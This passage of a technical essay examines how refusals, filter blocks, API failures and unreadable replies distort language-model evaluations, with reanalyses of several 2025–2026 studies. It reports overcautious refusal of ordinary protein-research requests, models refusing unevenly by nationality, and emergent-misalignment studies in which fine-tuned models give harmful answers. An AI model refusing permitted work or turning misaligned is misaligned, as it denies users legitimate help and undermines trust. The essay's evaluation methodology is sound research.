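| Llama's refusals | North Korean | American | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts about feelings | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 (1.52 to 3.31) |
| Prompts about decisions | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 (1.51 to 2.07) |

Kashif and colleagues scored the replies with seven automatic tools: two word lists, a classifier trained on toxic comments, and four language models acting as judges. With refusals deleted, some tools showed a difference in the answers about feelings. The Llama judge flagged answers about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans. That ratio excludes the 63 refusals in the same set.

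Putting the refusals back made the difference look smaller. A refusal such as "I can't assist with that request" contains nothing biased, and the Llama judge flagged only 17 of the 154 refusals. If a tool scores every refusal as unbiased, each group's rate is multiplied by the share of its prompts that got an answer, which makes the group that Llama refused more often look better treated. In the set about feelings, Llama answered 137 of 180 prompts about North Koreans and 160 of 180 about Americans. The ratio of their rates should therefore fall from 2.38 to about 2.04, and the measured value was 2.03.

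One word list, HurtLex, detected the refusals only by accident. Its ratio rose from 0.79 to 1.18 when they were included because the software had split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is an entry in HurtLex. Without that entry, the ratio was 0.77.

Kashif and colleagues do not expect a better judge to solve the problem, because a judge sees one reply at a time and the unfairness lies in the difference between groups. This is slightly too strong, because if a judge flagged every refusal as harmful, the rates for the two groups would move apart and anyone comparing them would notice. But such a judge would just be counting refusals, which a text search can do with less computation, and its score would mix refusals with biased answers.

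The study shows that this kind of disparity can exist and go unscored, but not how common it is. Two of the three models never refused, and all three are far smaller than the models most people use. Llama may also have been reacting to sanctions on North Korea rather than to the nationality itself, and data on only two nationalities can't separate these explanations.

The refusals on prompts about decisions are also hard to interpret, because half of these prompts asked about helping the person and half about declining to help. Refusing to assist with denying someone housing hardly counts as denying that person service. Llama refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans, so it must have refused at least 28 of the 30 about helping them. Its 33 refusals about Americans could include anywhere from 3 to 30 about helping. The published totals therefore don't show the size of the gap in help offered.

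### Equal scores and unequal treatment

A small invented example shows how a test can miss unequal treatment completely. A model receives 100 prompts about each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 10 | 50 |
| Biased answer | 9 | 5 |
| Unbiased answer | 81 | 45 |
| Bias rate among answers | 10% | 10% |
| Bias rate if refusals count as unbiased | 9% | 5% |
| Share of prompts with an unbiased answer | 81% | 45% |

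Deleting refusals gives the groups equal scores, while counting them as unbiased makes the model seem to favour group B. But people asking about group B get a usable, unbiased answer little more than half as often as people asking about group A.

A refusal is an outcome, so the researcher knows what happened to all 200 prompts. Worst-case bounds are the wrong tool here because they would put group B's bias rate between 5% and 55%, as if half the results were unknown.

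Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate alongside the bias rate among answers. They also recommend recording replies that give a disclaimer and then an answer as a third category. Both suggestions are sensible, but the bias rate among answers still needs careful interpretation, because refusals change which replies are left to score.

In their own data, for example, some answers about feelings opened with a reminder that the writer was an AI. The reminder appeared in 17.5% of the answers about Americans and 5.8% of those about North Koreans, a gap of 11.7 points. But Llama, which gave most of the reminders, wrote 40 of the 160 answers about Americans and only 17 of the 137 about North Koreans. It gave the reminder at similar rates in the two groups, 45% and 41%. If it had answered every prompt and kept those rates, the gap would have been 6.3 points. Nearly half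 of the observed gap therefore comes from Llama's missing answers.

A researcher can avoid this by comparing only pairs of prompts that the same model answered for both groups. For Llama, that would leave at most 17 of 60 pairs, too few for a precise comparison. Another approach, which Kashif and colleagues attribute to Himelstein and colleagues, is to steer the model past its refusal and score what it then writes. This recovers some text, but the steered model no longer behaves as it does for its users.

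### Refusals across 41 groups

A much broader study suggests that uneven refusals extend beyond North Korea and beyond one small model. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as an essay on why members of some group shouldn't hold important jobs. They filled in each template with 41 groups defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ran Gemini with its adjustable safety filters off and again with them set to block only the most clearly unsafe content.

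Among religions, the models most often refused requests to attack Jews and Muslims, and least often refused requests to attack Taoists. Americans, Canadians and the French were consistently among the least refused nationalities. Mexicans were among the three most refused in every model, which sanctions can't explain. GPT-4o showed no significant difference between genders, but every other combination of model and attribute showed some difference.

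In this study, a refusal is the desired outcome, so the French are less protected because the models were more willing to write something nasty about them. In the study by Kashif and colleagues, a high refusal rate mostly means that a group gets less help. Readers therefore can't tell from a table of refusal rates which group is worse off unless they know what the prompts asked for.

Khorramrouz and Levy kept refusals in their data as one of three outcomes. The others were compliance and partial refusal, where the model does what was asked but adds a warning. Searching for common refusal phrases was enough to classify about 72% of the replies as refusals. Deleting those replies would have removed most of the data and nearly all of the evidence about which groups the models protect. Partial refusals also matter, because an essay that opens with a disclaimer can still insult Canadians.

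### Filter blocks in safety rates

A filter block usually lowers a model's score on a science or programming test and usually raises it on a safety test. As with benchmark scores, how to count blocks in a safety score depends on whether the score describes the service or the underlying model. A block is a safe outcome for the service, but a safety score made up mostly of blocks gives little indication of how the model would behave without the filter.

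*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 frontier models and an open-weight control on 141 requests for help with protein research. The requests came in sets of three that shared a task but had different targets: an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one from a toxin or an organism under the strictest controls. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for the control, Llama 3.3 70B, to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

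After adjustment for task and risk level, the odds of a refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's four models as for the others (95% interval 5.7 to 77.6, allowing for similarity among replies from the same model). Weidener and colleagues attribute this difference to the access path, meaning everything between the customer's request and the reply, including filters, and not specifically to the models' weights. Their main evidence is that 2,218 of Anthropic's 2,223 refusals (99.8%) had the same recorded reason, "safety policy", which they interpret as a sign that the refusals were produced by a few standard templates.

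The scoring method may have produced much of that uniformity. The benchmark records certain filter blocks as safety-policy refusals without showing them to the judges. In a follow-up run with different instructions, the vast majority of Anthropic's refusals were blocks of this kind. If the main run was similar, the 99.8% largely reflects the coding rule. The conclusion about the access path still holds, because a reply marked as filtered is better evidence of a filter than a reason that judges infer from the reply's wording.

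The follow-up run tested five models with four different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Overall refusal rates varied across the prompts by at most 6.7 points for Anthropic's two models, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three. This is consistent with a separate filter that is little affected by the system prompt. But Anthropic's models were already refusing every request about dangerous targets, so an instruction to be more careful couldn't raise those rates. On the requests about ordinary human proteins, Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate ranged from 41.7% to 61.7%. Either the system prompt affects the filter or the model itself was declining some of the requests.

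Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 clearly dangerous requests that any safe model should refuse. Each Anthropic model refused in all 75 of its trials, and every refusal was a block. The service therefore scored perfectly, but the trials don't measure how often the models would have refused on their own, so the worst-case bounds on that rate are 0% and 100%.

The same uncertainty affects their comparison of successive models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of requests about ordinary human proteins, up from 33.3% for Opus 4.6. Both models refused every request in the most dangerous category. They reasonably call this a step backwards, since researchers got less help and the test showed no added protection. Without a count of the requests the filter blocked, though, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic changed the model, the filter or both.

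The definition of a refusal also affects the rates. In the methods section, refusals are direct refusals and replies with no usable content, which can include truncated ones. In the results tables, they are direct and indirect refusals, where an indirect refusal is a reply that answers a different or narrower question than the one asked. For the most dangerous targets, GPT-5.4 Mini's refusal rate is 31.0% under the first definition and 42.1% under the second.

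Recording the outcomes separately avoids most of these problems. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of a filter placed around a small Qwen model, records whether each prompt was answered, refused by the model, blocked at input or blocked at output. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, splits its rate of harmless outcomes into refusals (including blocks) and safe answers. Without this split, a service that blocks everything would get a perfect safety score.

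*Harm or Humor* (2026), a benchmark on harmful jokes, instead counts a blocked or empty reply as an answer of "harmful". It describes this as a conservative choice that keeps difficult samples in the test. But a filter probably blocks harmful jokes more often than harmless ones, so the rule may mostly credit the model with correct answers it never gave. The rule makes almost no difference to this benchmark's results because well under 1% of replies were blocked or empty.

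### Exclusion of incoherent answers after training

Some studies exclude answers because of their quality, which is a particular problem when the experiment changes that quality. The best-known case is research on *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that after they trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly.

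Most later studies of the effect use another language model as a judge, which scores each reply from 0 to 100 on both alignment (how well it fits human values) and coherence (whether it makes sense). *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several authors with the original work, counts a reply as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30. It calculates the rate of misaligned replies only from those that remain after removing replies with a coherence score of 50 or less, clear refusals and, in some experiments, replies that consist of code or recipes.

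Training can change how many replies remain after incoherent ones are dropped. Suppose a model gives 1,000 coherent replies before training and 50 of them are misaligned, a rate of 5%. Training then turns 400 of the aligned replies into gibberish. The measured rate rises to 50 out of 600, or 8.3%, although the number of misaligned replies hasn't changed. If the gibberish had instead replaced the misaligned replies, the rate would have fallen to zero. In the bias formula, training changes both the missing share and the missing mean, so the bias doesn't cancel when a researcher compares the model before and after.

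In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets and measured their coherence. The average share of coherent replies fell in every model, by 26.5 points in Qwen3-8B and by 0.1 points in Qwen3.8-27B. The benchmark excludes incoherent replies, so it drops at least 26.5% of Qwen3-8B's replies after training, averaged over the datasets. Domingues and colleagues warn that the remaining replies may be a skewed sample. They also note that the models that lost the most coherence weren't consistently the most misaligned. This makes it less likely that incoherence alone produces the effect, but it doesn't show how excluding replies changed any one model's misalignment rate.

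The choice of denominator can matter even when harmful replies are rare. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on two harmless but odd datasets, unpopular tastes in art and toilet humour, and collected 1,200 replies from each version.

| | Unpopular tastes | Toilet humour |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent replies | 918 | 1,039 |
| Misaligned replies | 54 | 47 |
| Share of coherent replies | 5.9% | 4.5% |
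| Share of all replies | 4.5% | 3.9% |

The gap between the two versions is 1.4 points among coherent replies and 0.6 points among all replies. Both gaps are within sampling error, but a larger study could easily report the 1.4 points as a finding, even though more than half of it comes from leaving incoherent replies out of the denominator. The choice of judge has a larger effect. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same replies with different judges and different rules for scores exactly at the threshold, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

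*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual reason for a coherence test, which is that gibberish and refusals might get low alignment scores without being harmful. That is a good reason not to count them as misaligned, but it doesn't justify removing them from the total, because a researcher can do the first without the second.

Keeping them in the total also has a drawback. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers added a signal of increasing strength to a model's internal activations, without training the model. Misalignment rose with the strength of the signal while the replies stayed fluent. At a still higher strength, the text became incoherent, and the share of all replies that were both coherent and misaligned fell. Anyone who looked only at that share would think the model was recovering.

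The share of all replies better measures how often users would receive a coherent harmful answer. Most researchers on this subject want to know whether training has changed the model's values. The share of coherent replies is closer to measuring that, but it compares models fairly only if they produce similar proportions of coherent text. A control model trained on the same prompts with harmless answers helps if its coherence falls by about as much. Domingues and colleagues have such controls for twelve of their thirteen datasets, and the controls show almost no misalignment.

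Excluding code and recipes is easier to defend. Dubiński and colleagues trained one model on recipes in which the fish dishes were poisonous. If that model answers an ordinary question with another recipe, it may only be repeating what it learned, whereas emergent misalignment means harmful behaviour outside the subject of the training. But the training also makes the model answer with recipes more often, so the number of excluded replies will probably differ between versions of the model. The same applies to models trained on code. On some questions, the misalignment rate fell as the proportion of insecure code in the training data rose. Dubiński and colleagues rule out random variation between training runs as the cause, but the exclusions could have contributed. The number of replies removed at each proportion would help show whether they did.

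Domingues and colleagues count refusals differently depending on the behaviour being tested. In tests of dangerous, abusive or anti-human content, a refusal is the right response, so they keep it in the denominator. In tests of hallucination, deception, flattery and discrimination, the judge compares the reply with a reference answer, which it can't do with a refusal, so they leave refusals out of these rates and report the refusal rate separately. This works well for hallucination, because a model that declines to answer hasn't invented anything, but it is riskier for discrimination. If training made a model refuse questions about one group, the discrimination score would leave out those refusals, and an overall refusal rate wouldn't show which group they concerned.

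## Two studies that estimated the effect of their missing responses

Most of the studies described so far leave readers to work out how much the missing answers matter. Two studies from 2026 include reanalyses of their results under different assumptions about the missing answers. One study measured a very large effect and the other a small one, and this difference matters more than how many answers each had lost.

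### API failures in MIRROR

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether language models act on what they know about their own weaknesses. In one experiment, 16 models were given tasks with two components, each needing a different skill, such as arithmetic or spatial reasoning. For each component, the model could answer, use a tool or pass the work on. A *confident failure* occurs when a model answers a component by itself, in one of its weak skills, and gets it wrong. The average rate of confident failures was 0.600 when the models chose for themselves and 0.143, a reduction of 76%, when a separate program chose for them using each model's scores from an earlier experiment.

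This experiment lost 28.02% of its components to API failures. The paper's description of the dataset gives a lower figure, 3 to 4% of records, for the models that stayed in the study. The higher figure may include a model that Wang excluded because all its calls failed, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

To see whether the losses were random, Wang tested whether missing answers were associated with the model, the task format, the subject, the difficulty or the length of the response. Wang also fitted logistic regressions, which estimate the probability of a missing answer from such features. If answers are missing completely at random, no feature should predict the losses better than chance. The results suggested that some features did, which is a reason to doubt Qu and colleagues' assumption that rate limits and slow connections remove answers completely at random.

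These tests can rule out only the mildest mechanism and can't show whether the losses depend on the answers themselves. Response length is also an odd feature to test for API failures, because a failed call has no response, and a length of zero will "predict" the failure whatever caused it. Length makes more sense for replies that arrived but that the scoring program couldn't read, which made up 4.96% of the answers in the earlier experiment.

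Wang then recalculated the reduction in four ways. The last column below gives the reduction implied by the two average rates.

| Analysis | Rate when the model decides | Rate when the program decides | Reported reduction | Implied reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-case | 0.6450 | 0.1890 | 72.9% | 70.7% |
| Missing-as-failure | 0.7059 | 0.3485 | 55.5% | 50.6% |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.6463 | 0.1889 | 72.9% | 70.8% |
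| Bounds for answers missing not at random | not given | not given | 12.3% to 77.8% | not available |

The reported reductions don't match the rates beside them, probably because Wang calculated a percentage for each model and then averaged the percentages. Suppose one model's rate falls from 0.90 to 0.45, a reduction of 50%, and another's falls from 0.30 to 0.03, a reduction of 90%. The average reduction is 70%, but the average rate falls from 0.60 to 0.24, which is 60%. Either method is defensible, but the 76% in the paper's abstract comes from the average rates, so the figure to compare it with is 70.7%. (The main text also gives slightly different reductions from the appendix: 73.5%, 55.9% and 73.5%.)

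### Inverse probability weighting

In inverse probability weighting, the researcher estimates the probability that each kind of call returns a usable answer, then weights each usable answer by one divided by that probability. If half the calls of some kind succeed, each of their answers counts twice, once for itself and once for a similar call that failed. The result is the weighted average of the usable answers.

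The earlier example of timeouts on long documents, with its true error rate of 20%, shows the arithmetic.

| | Short documents | Long documents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned calls | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Usable answers | 500 | 250 | 750 |
| Errors among them | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| Probability of a usable answer | 1.0 | 0.5 | |
| Weight | 1 | 2 | |
| Weighted answers | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Weighted errors | 50 | 150 | 200 |

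The weighted rate is 200 out of 1,000, matching the true 20%, whereas the complete-case rate was 16.7%. With many features, some combinations contain few calls, so researchers usually estimate the probabilities with a logistic regression instead of a table.

Suppose the researcher had recorded each document's file format but not its length, and that long documents were equally common in both formats. In each format, 375 of 500 calls succeed, so every usable answer gets the same weight, 4/3. The weights cancel, so both methods give 16.7%, which is 3.3 points too low.

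More generally, the weighted rate minus the complete-case rate equals the covariance between weights and answers divided by the average weight, both calculated over the usable answers. The two rates agree if the recorded features don't predict the losses, or if they predict the losses but not the answers.

In MIRROR, weighting moved one rate by 0.13 points and the other by 0.01. The features predicted the losses, so the weights presumably varied but were almost unrelated to confident failures. If Wang calculated a rate for each model before averaging, the weighted and unweighted rates would agree partly by construction. When a model's calls often fail, all its answers get a higher weight, which cancels out within that model's own rate. The close agreement therefore shows that the recorded features don't reveal a bias, but it's weak evidence that there isn't one.

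Weighting can't correct for losses that depend on the answer itself. If a copyright filter removes the replies that contain copied text, the replies left in each group don't represent the missing ones, and giving them more weight keeps the bias. Weighting also can't recover a group with no usable answers, such as the excluded model whose calls all failed. If only 2 of a group's 100 calls return usable answers, each answer gets a weight of 50, so one unusual answer can change the result a lot.

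### The range of possible reductions

Wang calls missing-as-failure scoring conservative, and it does shrink the effect. Counting every missing component as a confident failure raises the rate by 6.1 points when the model decides and by 16.0 points when the program decides. The second increase is larger mainly because the program condition had far fewer failures to begin with.

A harsher assumption is that all the missing components were failures when the program decided and none were when the model decided. With 28% of components missing in each condition, the rates would then be 0.416 and 0.464, a reduction of only 10%. The opposite assumption gives a reduction of 82%. Wang's own bounds of 12.3% to 77.8% are nearly as wide, although the paper labels them "moderate". They depend on a setting, α = 0.5, that the appendix doesn't define, so readers can't tell whether the bounds would include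 zero under a stricter setting.

The worst-case bounds also depend on how many answers were missing, which is uncertain. If the losses were spread evenly across models, the rates that count missing answers as failures imply that about 17% of components were missing in one condition and 20% in the other. The bounds would then run from 35% to 78%.

The effect has the same direction in all of these calculations, but its size varies a lot. A company deciding whether to pay for such a program might accept a reduction of 70% and reject one of 12%. The true figure is probably much closer to the top of the range, because API failures usually have technical causes. Wang sent most of the calls to a free service, 32 at a time for each model, so rate limits are a likely cause.

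Wang could probably narrow the range without any new calls. The program bases its decisions on scores from the earlier experiment, so those decisions don't depend on whether the later call succeeds. If the program would have taken a missing component away from the model, that component couldn't have been a confident failure, so Wang doesn't need to count it as one in the worst case.

### Unreadable answers in AMEL

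Companies that use a model to judge many items often put them all in one conversation to save money. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether the model's earlier answers influence its later ones. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production. Each question came either alone, as a baseline, or after 5 to 50 earlier turns in which the answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly split. Temkit asked each question ten times per condition.

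The bias score for each combination of item, model and history is the share of target answers after the history minus the share at baseline. The target answer is "yes" after a mostly positive history and "no" after the other two histories. The 8,387 scores averaged −0.054, or about −5 percentage points. Dividing this average by the standard deviation gives an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of −0.17.

Temkit interprets the negative average as a shift towards "no", but by the paper's own formula, a negative score after a mostly negative history means fewer "no" answers than at baseline. The paper's most extreme examples fit the formula, because the model goes from ten "no" answers to ten "yes" answers. On this reading, all three kinds of history moved models towards "yes", and the shifts partly cancelled in the average because they were scored against opposite targets. This sign problem affects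 the study's findings more than any missing answer could, but the reanalysis of the missing answers is still a useful example.

Temkit's scoring program couldn't read 5,965 of the 84,088 responses (7.09%). Many of these were long answers that began with phrases such as "This depends on". The unreadable share was 9.71% at baseline, 6.29% after mostly "no" answers, 7.38% after mostly "yes" answers and 6.96% after an even split.

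A chi-squared test compares these counts with the counts expected if every condition had the same rate. At 7.09%, about 460 of the roughly 6,500 baseline calls would have been unreadable, but about 630 were. The test squares each gap, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results for readable and unreadable answers in all conditions. The total was 96.58 with three degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value below 10⁻²⁰. That p-value is too small because the test treats ten repeats of one question as ten independent observations. But even if the repeats always failed together, the statistic would be about 9.7 and the p-value about 0.02.

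The earlier turns probably show a model what a short answer looks like, so it hedges less. If so, the history affects both which questions get a readable answer and what that answer is. Dropping the unreadable answers would then mean comparing partly different sets of questions.

Temkit first checked the result by leaving out Claude Opus 4.6, which had 22.3% unreadable answers, and *d* stayed at −0.17. But Temkit reports that Opus had about the same rate in every condition, so Opus can't have caused much of the difference between conditions. Leaving out Qwen3 30B, which had more unreadable answers (28.4%), would have been more useful.

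The second check was *adversarial imputation*, which fills in every missing answer in whichever way most damages the finding. If the finding is that a rate is higher in one condition than another, the researcher fills the gaps so as to lower the first rate and raise the second. It is a way of calculating worst-case bounds, with the advantage that the researcher can run the usual analysis on the filled-in data. Temkit did this in both directions. The effect size shrank to −0.025 in one and grew to −0.32 in the other. (The paper swaps the descriptions of the two fillings, another result of the confusion about signs, but that doesn't change the range.)

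Temkit concludes that the sign is robust but the magnitude isn't. The magnitude clearly isn't robust, since −0.025 is about a seventh of the original estimate. The −0.025 estimate also has a t-statistic of only −2.33, which isn't significant after the paper's correction for 22 tests.

The claim about the sign is less secure. Every analysis has 8,387 bias scores, so Temkit seems to have left out combinations with no readable answers instead of filling them in. Since 9.7% of baseline answers and about 6.9% of the rest were unreadable, full worst-case bounds on the average shift should be about 17 points apart. Temkit's bounds, converted from effect sizes, are only about 10 points apart. Bounds of the full width, centred on the observed shift, would run from roughly −14 to +3 points, which includes zero.

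DeepSeek V4 Flash provides better evidence that an effect exists, because almost none of its answers were missing. Only 4 of its 8,190 responses were unreadable, and its effect size was −0.20. No assumption about those four responses could remove a shift of 7 points. This is only one model, but it shows that missing answers alone didn't produce the effect.

Unlike the components lost in MIRROR, these answers still exist as text. A person could read a random sample of a few hundred and record how many leaned towards one answer, which would reveal more about the missing answers than any imputation. Temkit had already replaced a program that favoured "no" when reading responses with one that treated both answers alike, which changed the effect size on the same responses from −0.14 to −0.17.

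### Doubly robust estimation

A researcher can weight the usable answers or predict the missing ones from the recorded features, and the *doubly robust estimator* does both. In *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025) studied this estimator for chatbot conversations in which people had rated only some of the replies. The same method works for calls that return no usable answer.

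The estimate is the average, over all planned calls, of

μ(X) + R × (Y − μ(X)) / π(X).

As before, X is the logged information about the call, Y is the answer, and R is 1 if the answer is usable and 0 if it isn't. μ(X) is the predicted answer and π(X) is the estimated probability that the answer is usable. Every call, including the failed ones, contributes its prediction. Usable answers also contribute the error in their prediction, divided by π(X). If the predictions are systematically too low for some kind of call, these added errors raise them by the right amount.

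In the document example, the correct predictions are 10% for short documents and 30% for long ones, and the correct weights are 1 for short documents and 2 for long ones. A researcher who ignored length would predict 16.7% for both and give every answer a weight of 4/3.

| | Correct weights | Wrong weights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Wrong predictions | 20.0% | 16.7% |

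The bias of the estimate depends on the product of the two models' errors, so two slightly wrong models can still give a good estimate. In large samples, the bias disappears if either model is correct, provided that the answers are missing at random given what is recorded and that no kind of call always fails.

Zeng and colleagues tested the doubly robust estimate in simulations where the true average was 5. With 10,000 observations, its mean squared error was about 0.06 if either the weighting model or the prediction model was correct. Weighting alone had an error of 2.70 when its model was wrong. When both models were wrong, the doubly robust estimate had an error of 2.58, worse than the 2.06 from using the wrong predictions alone. Adding a second method doesn't protect against bias if it misses the same information as the first, which is likely when both use the same log.

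Confidence intervals don't reveal this problem. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) simulated a case in which both models were wrong. The 95% intervals from the doubly robust estimator contained the true value in 0.35% of runs, and the intervals from weighting alone contained it in 2.5%.

Zeng and colleagues recommend asking how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be related to both the missing responses and the answers to remove the estimated effect. The researcher can then compare that strength with that of a recorded factor, such as question difficulty. This comparison seems more useful than calculating the adjusted rate more precisely.

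### Clustered errors for repeated calls

Ten calls on the same question give less information than one call on each of ten different questions. The answers tend to agree, and failures tend to recur because a filter that blocks a question once will often block it again. A standard error that treats the calls as independent is therefore too small.

*Clustered errors* correct for this by treating each question, with all its repeats, as one unit. The calculation adds up each question's deviations from the average before squaring them, so deviations in the same direction count for more than they would if squared separately. The researcher can also use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole questions at random, with all their calls, and recalculates the result each time.

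The correction can be large. In AMEL, the 8,387 bias scores came from only 63 items, or about 133 scores per item. Scores for the same item had a correlation of only 0.066, but a standard formula still multiplies the variance by 1 + (133 − 1) × 0.066, or 9.7, so the scores are equivalent to about 870 independent ones. Temkit's bootstrap by item gave an interval for *d* of −0.21 to −0.13, nearly twice as wide as one that treats the scores as independent.

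Zeng and colleagues found the same problem when they deleted some of the human ratings from a public set of 81,937 chatbot messages. The average of the remaining ratings was biased, and the doubly robust estimate was closer to the true average. For ratings of humour, the estimate's confidence interval contained the true average only when they used clustered standard errors. They made the deletions depend on features that the estimator could use, so the bias from ratings that are missing in real data will usually be harder to correct.

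### Choosing a method

Worst-case bounds are a sensible first step because they show whether further analysis is necessary. Suppose a study compares two conditions, each missing a share *m* of its answers, and observes rates A₁ and A₂ among the usable answers. The smallest possible true difference is (1 − m)(A₁ − A₂) − m. If the observed difference, A₁ − A₂, is greater than m / (1 − m), the direction of the effect is certain, apart from sampling error.

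| Share missing in each condition | Difference needed for a certain direction |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 points |
| 5% | 5.3 points |
| 10% | 11.1 points |
| 20% | 25.0 points |
| 28% | 38.9 points |

The two complete-case rates in MIRROR differed by 45.6 points, a gap large enough that its direction holds even with 28% of responses missing. AMEL had far fewer missing answers, but its average shift was only about 5 points, so those answers could reverse its direction.

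If the difference is well above the threshold and only the direction matters, a complete-case analysis reported with the bounds is enough. Weighting would take more work and is unlikely to change the conclusion.

If the size of a large effect also matters, as it does in MIRROR, weighting is worth using when the failures look technical and the log records what predicts them, such as input length, time of day and provider. Doubly robust estimation is worth the extra work if the logged variables also predict the answers reasonably well and every kind of call has a fair number of usable answers. Zeng and colleagues warn that doubly robust estimation becomes unstable when the probability of a usable answer is close to zero.

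For a small effect near or below the threshold, no adjustment can settle the direction without an assumption about the missing answers. It is then more useful to recover some of those answers by examining unreadable replies or finding out what a filter removed. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data (2026)* proposes using a related record where one survives, such as the transcript of a chat that the customer never rated. A model rates every transcript, and those ratings help to narrow the bounds even if they are biased. The method assumes that, among customers with the same true opinion and the same other recorded features, the model's rating is unrelated to whether the customer responded.

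If a filter removes the behaviour under study, weighting and doubly robust estimation are the wrong tools at any share missing.

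## Blank answers and errors caused by hosting providers

These methods work well only if the researcher knows why answers are missing. With an open-weight model, the cause is often the company hosting it. Many companies host the same model and sell access to it, and they differ in how often calls fail and how clearly they report failures.

### GLM-4.6 on 15 providers

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, tested how much the hosting provider affects a model's score. It ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond, the science test on which blocked answers lowered Fable 5's score by almost 38 points. Only the provider changed, and each score was the average of four runs of the 198 questions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes the resulting chart of 15 providers, in which Together and Fireworks scored around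 80%, while Mancer and AtlasCloud scored below 40%.

If a call still returned an error after three retries, Epoch AI counted the question as wrong. Counting errors as wrong answers makes sense in this test because the aim was to measure what a customer of each provider gets. On its own leaderboard, Epoch AI normally reruns failed questions until no errors remain.

One cause was rate limits, which led six providers to reject requests, mostly requests for GLM-4.6 sent through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. Fireworks ranked near the top when Epoch AI called it directly, but through OpenRouter it had both rate-limit errors and blank or cut-off replies. The customer's own program can make rate-limit errors more frequent. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes 100 test agents that all retried at the same fixed interval after a brief fault at the provider.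 Each wave of retries hit the rate limit again, and 25% of the requests failed permanently.

AtlasCloud, Mancer and Fireworks (through OpenRouter) also returned replies that were empty or stopped early, although they hadn't reached the token limit. Such replies can arrive marked as successes. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied how hosts of open-weight models reported errors in late 2025. They found replies with status 200 that had an empty body or contained an error message, and rated both kinds as very common. They give no counts, and several of them work for the routing service that collected the data. A program that retries only on error codes would accept both kinds of reply.

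Three providers, including Cerebras, cut answers off at a lower token limit than they advertised, even when the request set a higher one. Epoch AI dropped any provider whose known limit was too low for the model. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, for example, needs more than 32,000 tokens for this test. A few other calls ran past a ten-minute timeout or produced repetitive text until they reached the limit.

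The last cause involves no failed calls, so the error log would be empty. gpt-oss 120B has three levels of reasoning effort, but Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the chosen level correctly from OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at all three. A researcher would conclude that extra reasoning doesn't help on GPQA Diamond. This fault can't explain the scores of GLM-4.6, which is a different model.

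Epoch AI's article doesn't give a failure rate for each provider, so readers can't tell from it exactly how much of the 40-point gap comes from missing answers and how much from worse ones, although the organisation has published the underlying data. If GLM-4.6 is right on 80% of the questions it answers, a score of 40% means that half the questions had no usable answer. If only 30% had failed, the score would be 56%, and the other 16 points would have to come from worse answers.

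Failed calls probably account for most of the gap between the two lowest-scoring providers and the rest. Both are on Epoch AI's list of providers that returned empty or cut-off replies, though that list covers all the models it tested, not just GLM-4.6. Guessing on a four-option test gives 25%, so a copy of GLM-4.6 that answered everything and still scored under 40% would be badly broken.

The rest of the spread is harder to explain. Epoch AI mentions outdated chat templates (which format a conversation as model input), bugs in the serving software and differences in hardware, all of which can change an answer without removing it. It also found that providers served GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than older models. Small gaps may be due to chance, since repeated runs of the same set-up varied about as much as runs with different prompts and temperatures, where gpt-oss scored from 74% to 80%.

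### Settings lost between client and model

The reasoning level that never reached Bedrock is an example of a common fault. Each API has its own names for the same settings, so researchers who test many models often use a translator, which is a library or gateway that rewrites each request in the format the chosen model needs. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Conversation Preservation Across LLM APIs*, sent 51 test requests through 14 translation routes and compared each request before and after translation.

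On one route, the token limit was missing from all 51 translated requests. The published counts fit only the route from Anthropic's format to Google's through a library called `@musistudio/llms`. Anthropic calls the limit `max_tokens` and Google calls it `maxOutputTokens`, so the translator has to copy the value from one field to the other. If it doesn't, the request is still valid, and Google's API applies a default and returns status 200. The researcher's settings still include the original limit, so the paper's methods section will report a limit that was not applied.

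In live tests on two Gemini models, all 30 replies per model stayed within the token limit when it arrived, and none did when it was missing. Another translator added an allowance for reasoning to the limit, raising it from 100 tokens to 1,124. Every reply from two Claude models then exceeded the original 100.

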